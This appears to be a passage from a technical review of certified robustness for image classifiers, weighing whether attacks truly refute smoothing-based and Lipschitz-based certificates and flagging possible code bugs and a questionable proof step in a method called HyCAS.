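Sampling error may not be the whole explanation, because one certified radius was 2.6 times the attack radius. In a separate test on one face image, the certified radius calculated from 500 noisy copies was on average within 1.8% of the radius calculated from 10,000. That test used a different network and less noise, so it doesn't rule out larger errors on the digits.

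The attack may also have wrongly made the certificates look false. It reused the same noise for all evaluations of an image. It also averaged the angles around a circle, so that 175 and −175 degrees average to 180, while the certificate applies to the ordinary average, which is 0. Near the point where the angles wrap around, the attack may therefore have tested a different function from the certified one. Repeating the two tests with fresh noise and the ordinary average would show whether the certificates were false.

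Zhang and Frank describe the other 98 certificates as sound, and "definitively" so for the 18 where the attack found nothing. The attack can't establish this, since the true radius might be smaller than both the certified radius and the attack radius. Their tests on three simple functions, whose true radii they could compute, are better evidence. They tested ten points for each function, and no certificate exceeded the true radius.

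Violations caused by rounding errors usually lie just inside the computed radius, as in the attacks that Jin and colleagues published in 2022.

A bug can cause a much larger error. When Tobler, Syeda and Murray built their formally verified certifier in 2025, they found that earlier code for the same type of certificate could approve predictions that weren't robust. The formula was sound, but the code didn't always compute it correctly.

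Attacks can easily miss such faults when a certificate is conservative. Suppose the true radius is 3 and a correct program would certify 1. If a fault doubles the result to 2, the certificate is still true for this input, so no attack can find a violation. The same fault could produce false certificates for inputs whose true radius is closer to the correct certified radius. A machine-checked proof of the program therefore gives much stronger assurance than a long series of failed attacks.

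The proof behind HyCAS's certificates also has a step that needs checking, although nobody has found a violation. Dhar and colleagues show that each HyCAS block has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, then state that a network of stacked blocks also has a constant of at most 2. In general, these bounds multiply, giving 4 for two blocks and 2ᵏ for k blocks. Unless the blocks have another property that prevents this, certified radii based on a constant of 2 could be too large. The paper reports certified radii of up to 2.0 with σ = 0.25. At that σ, the standard smoothing procedure can certify at most 0.95 with 100,000 noisy copies, so the larger radii presumably depend on the Lipschitz argument.

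In 2026, a counterexample refuted a flatness-based certificate with a claimed radius of 0.0299. The violation occurred at 0.01, about a third of that distance, which is too far inside the radius for rounding at its edge to explain. Flatness at an input doesn't by itself limit how much the score changes nearby, as in the earlier example of a score that is flat around the input and then falls steeply.
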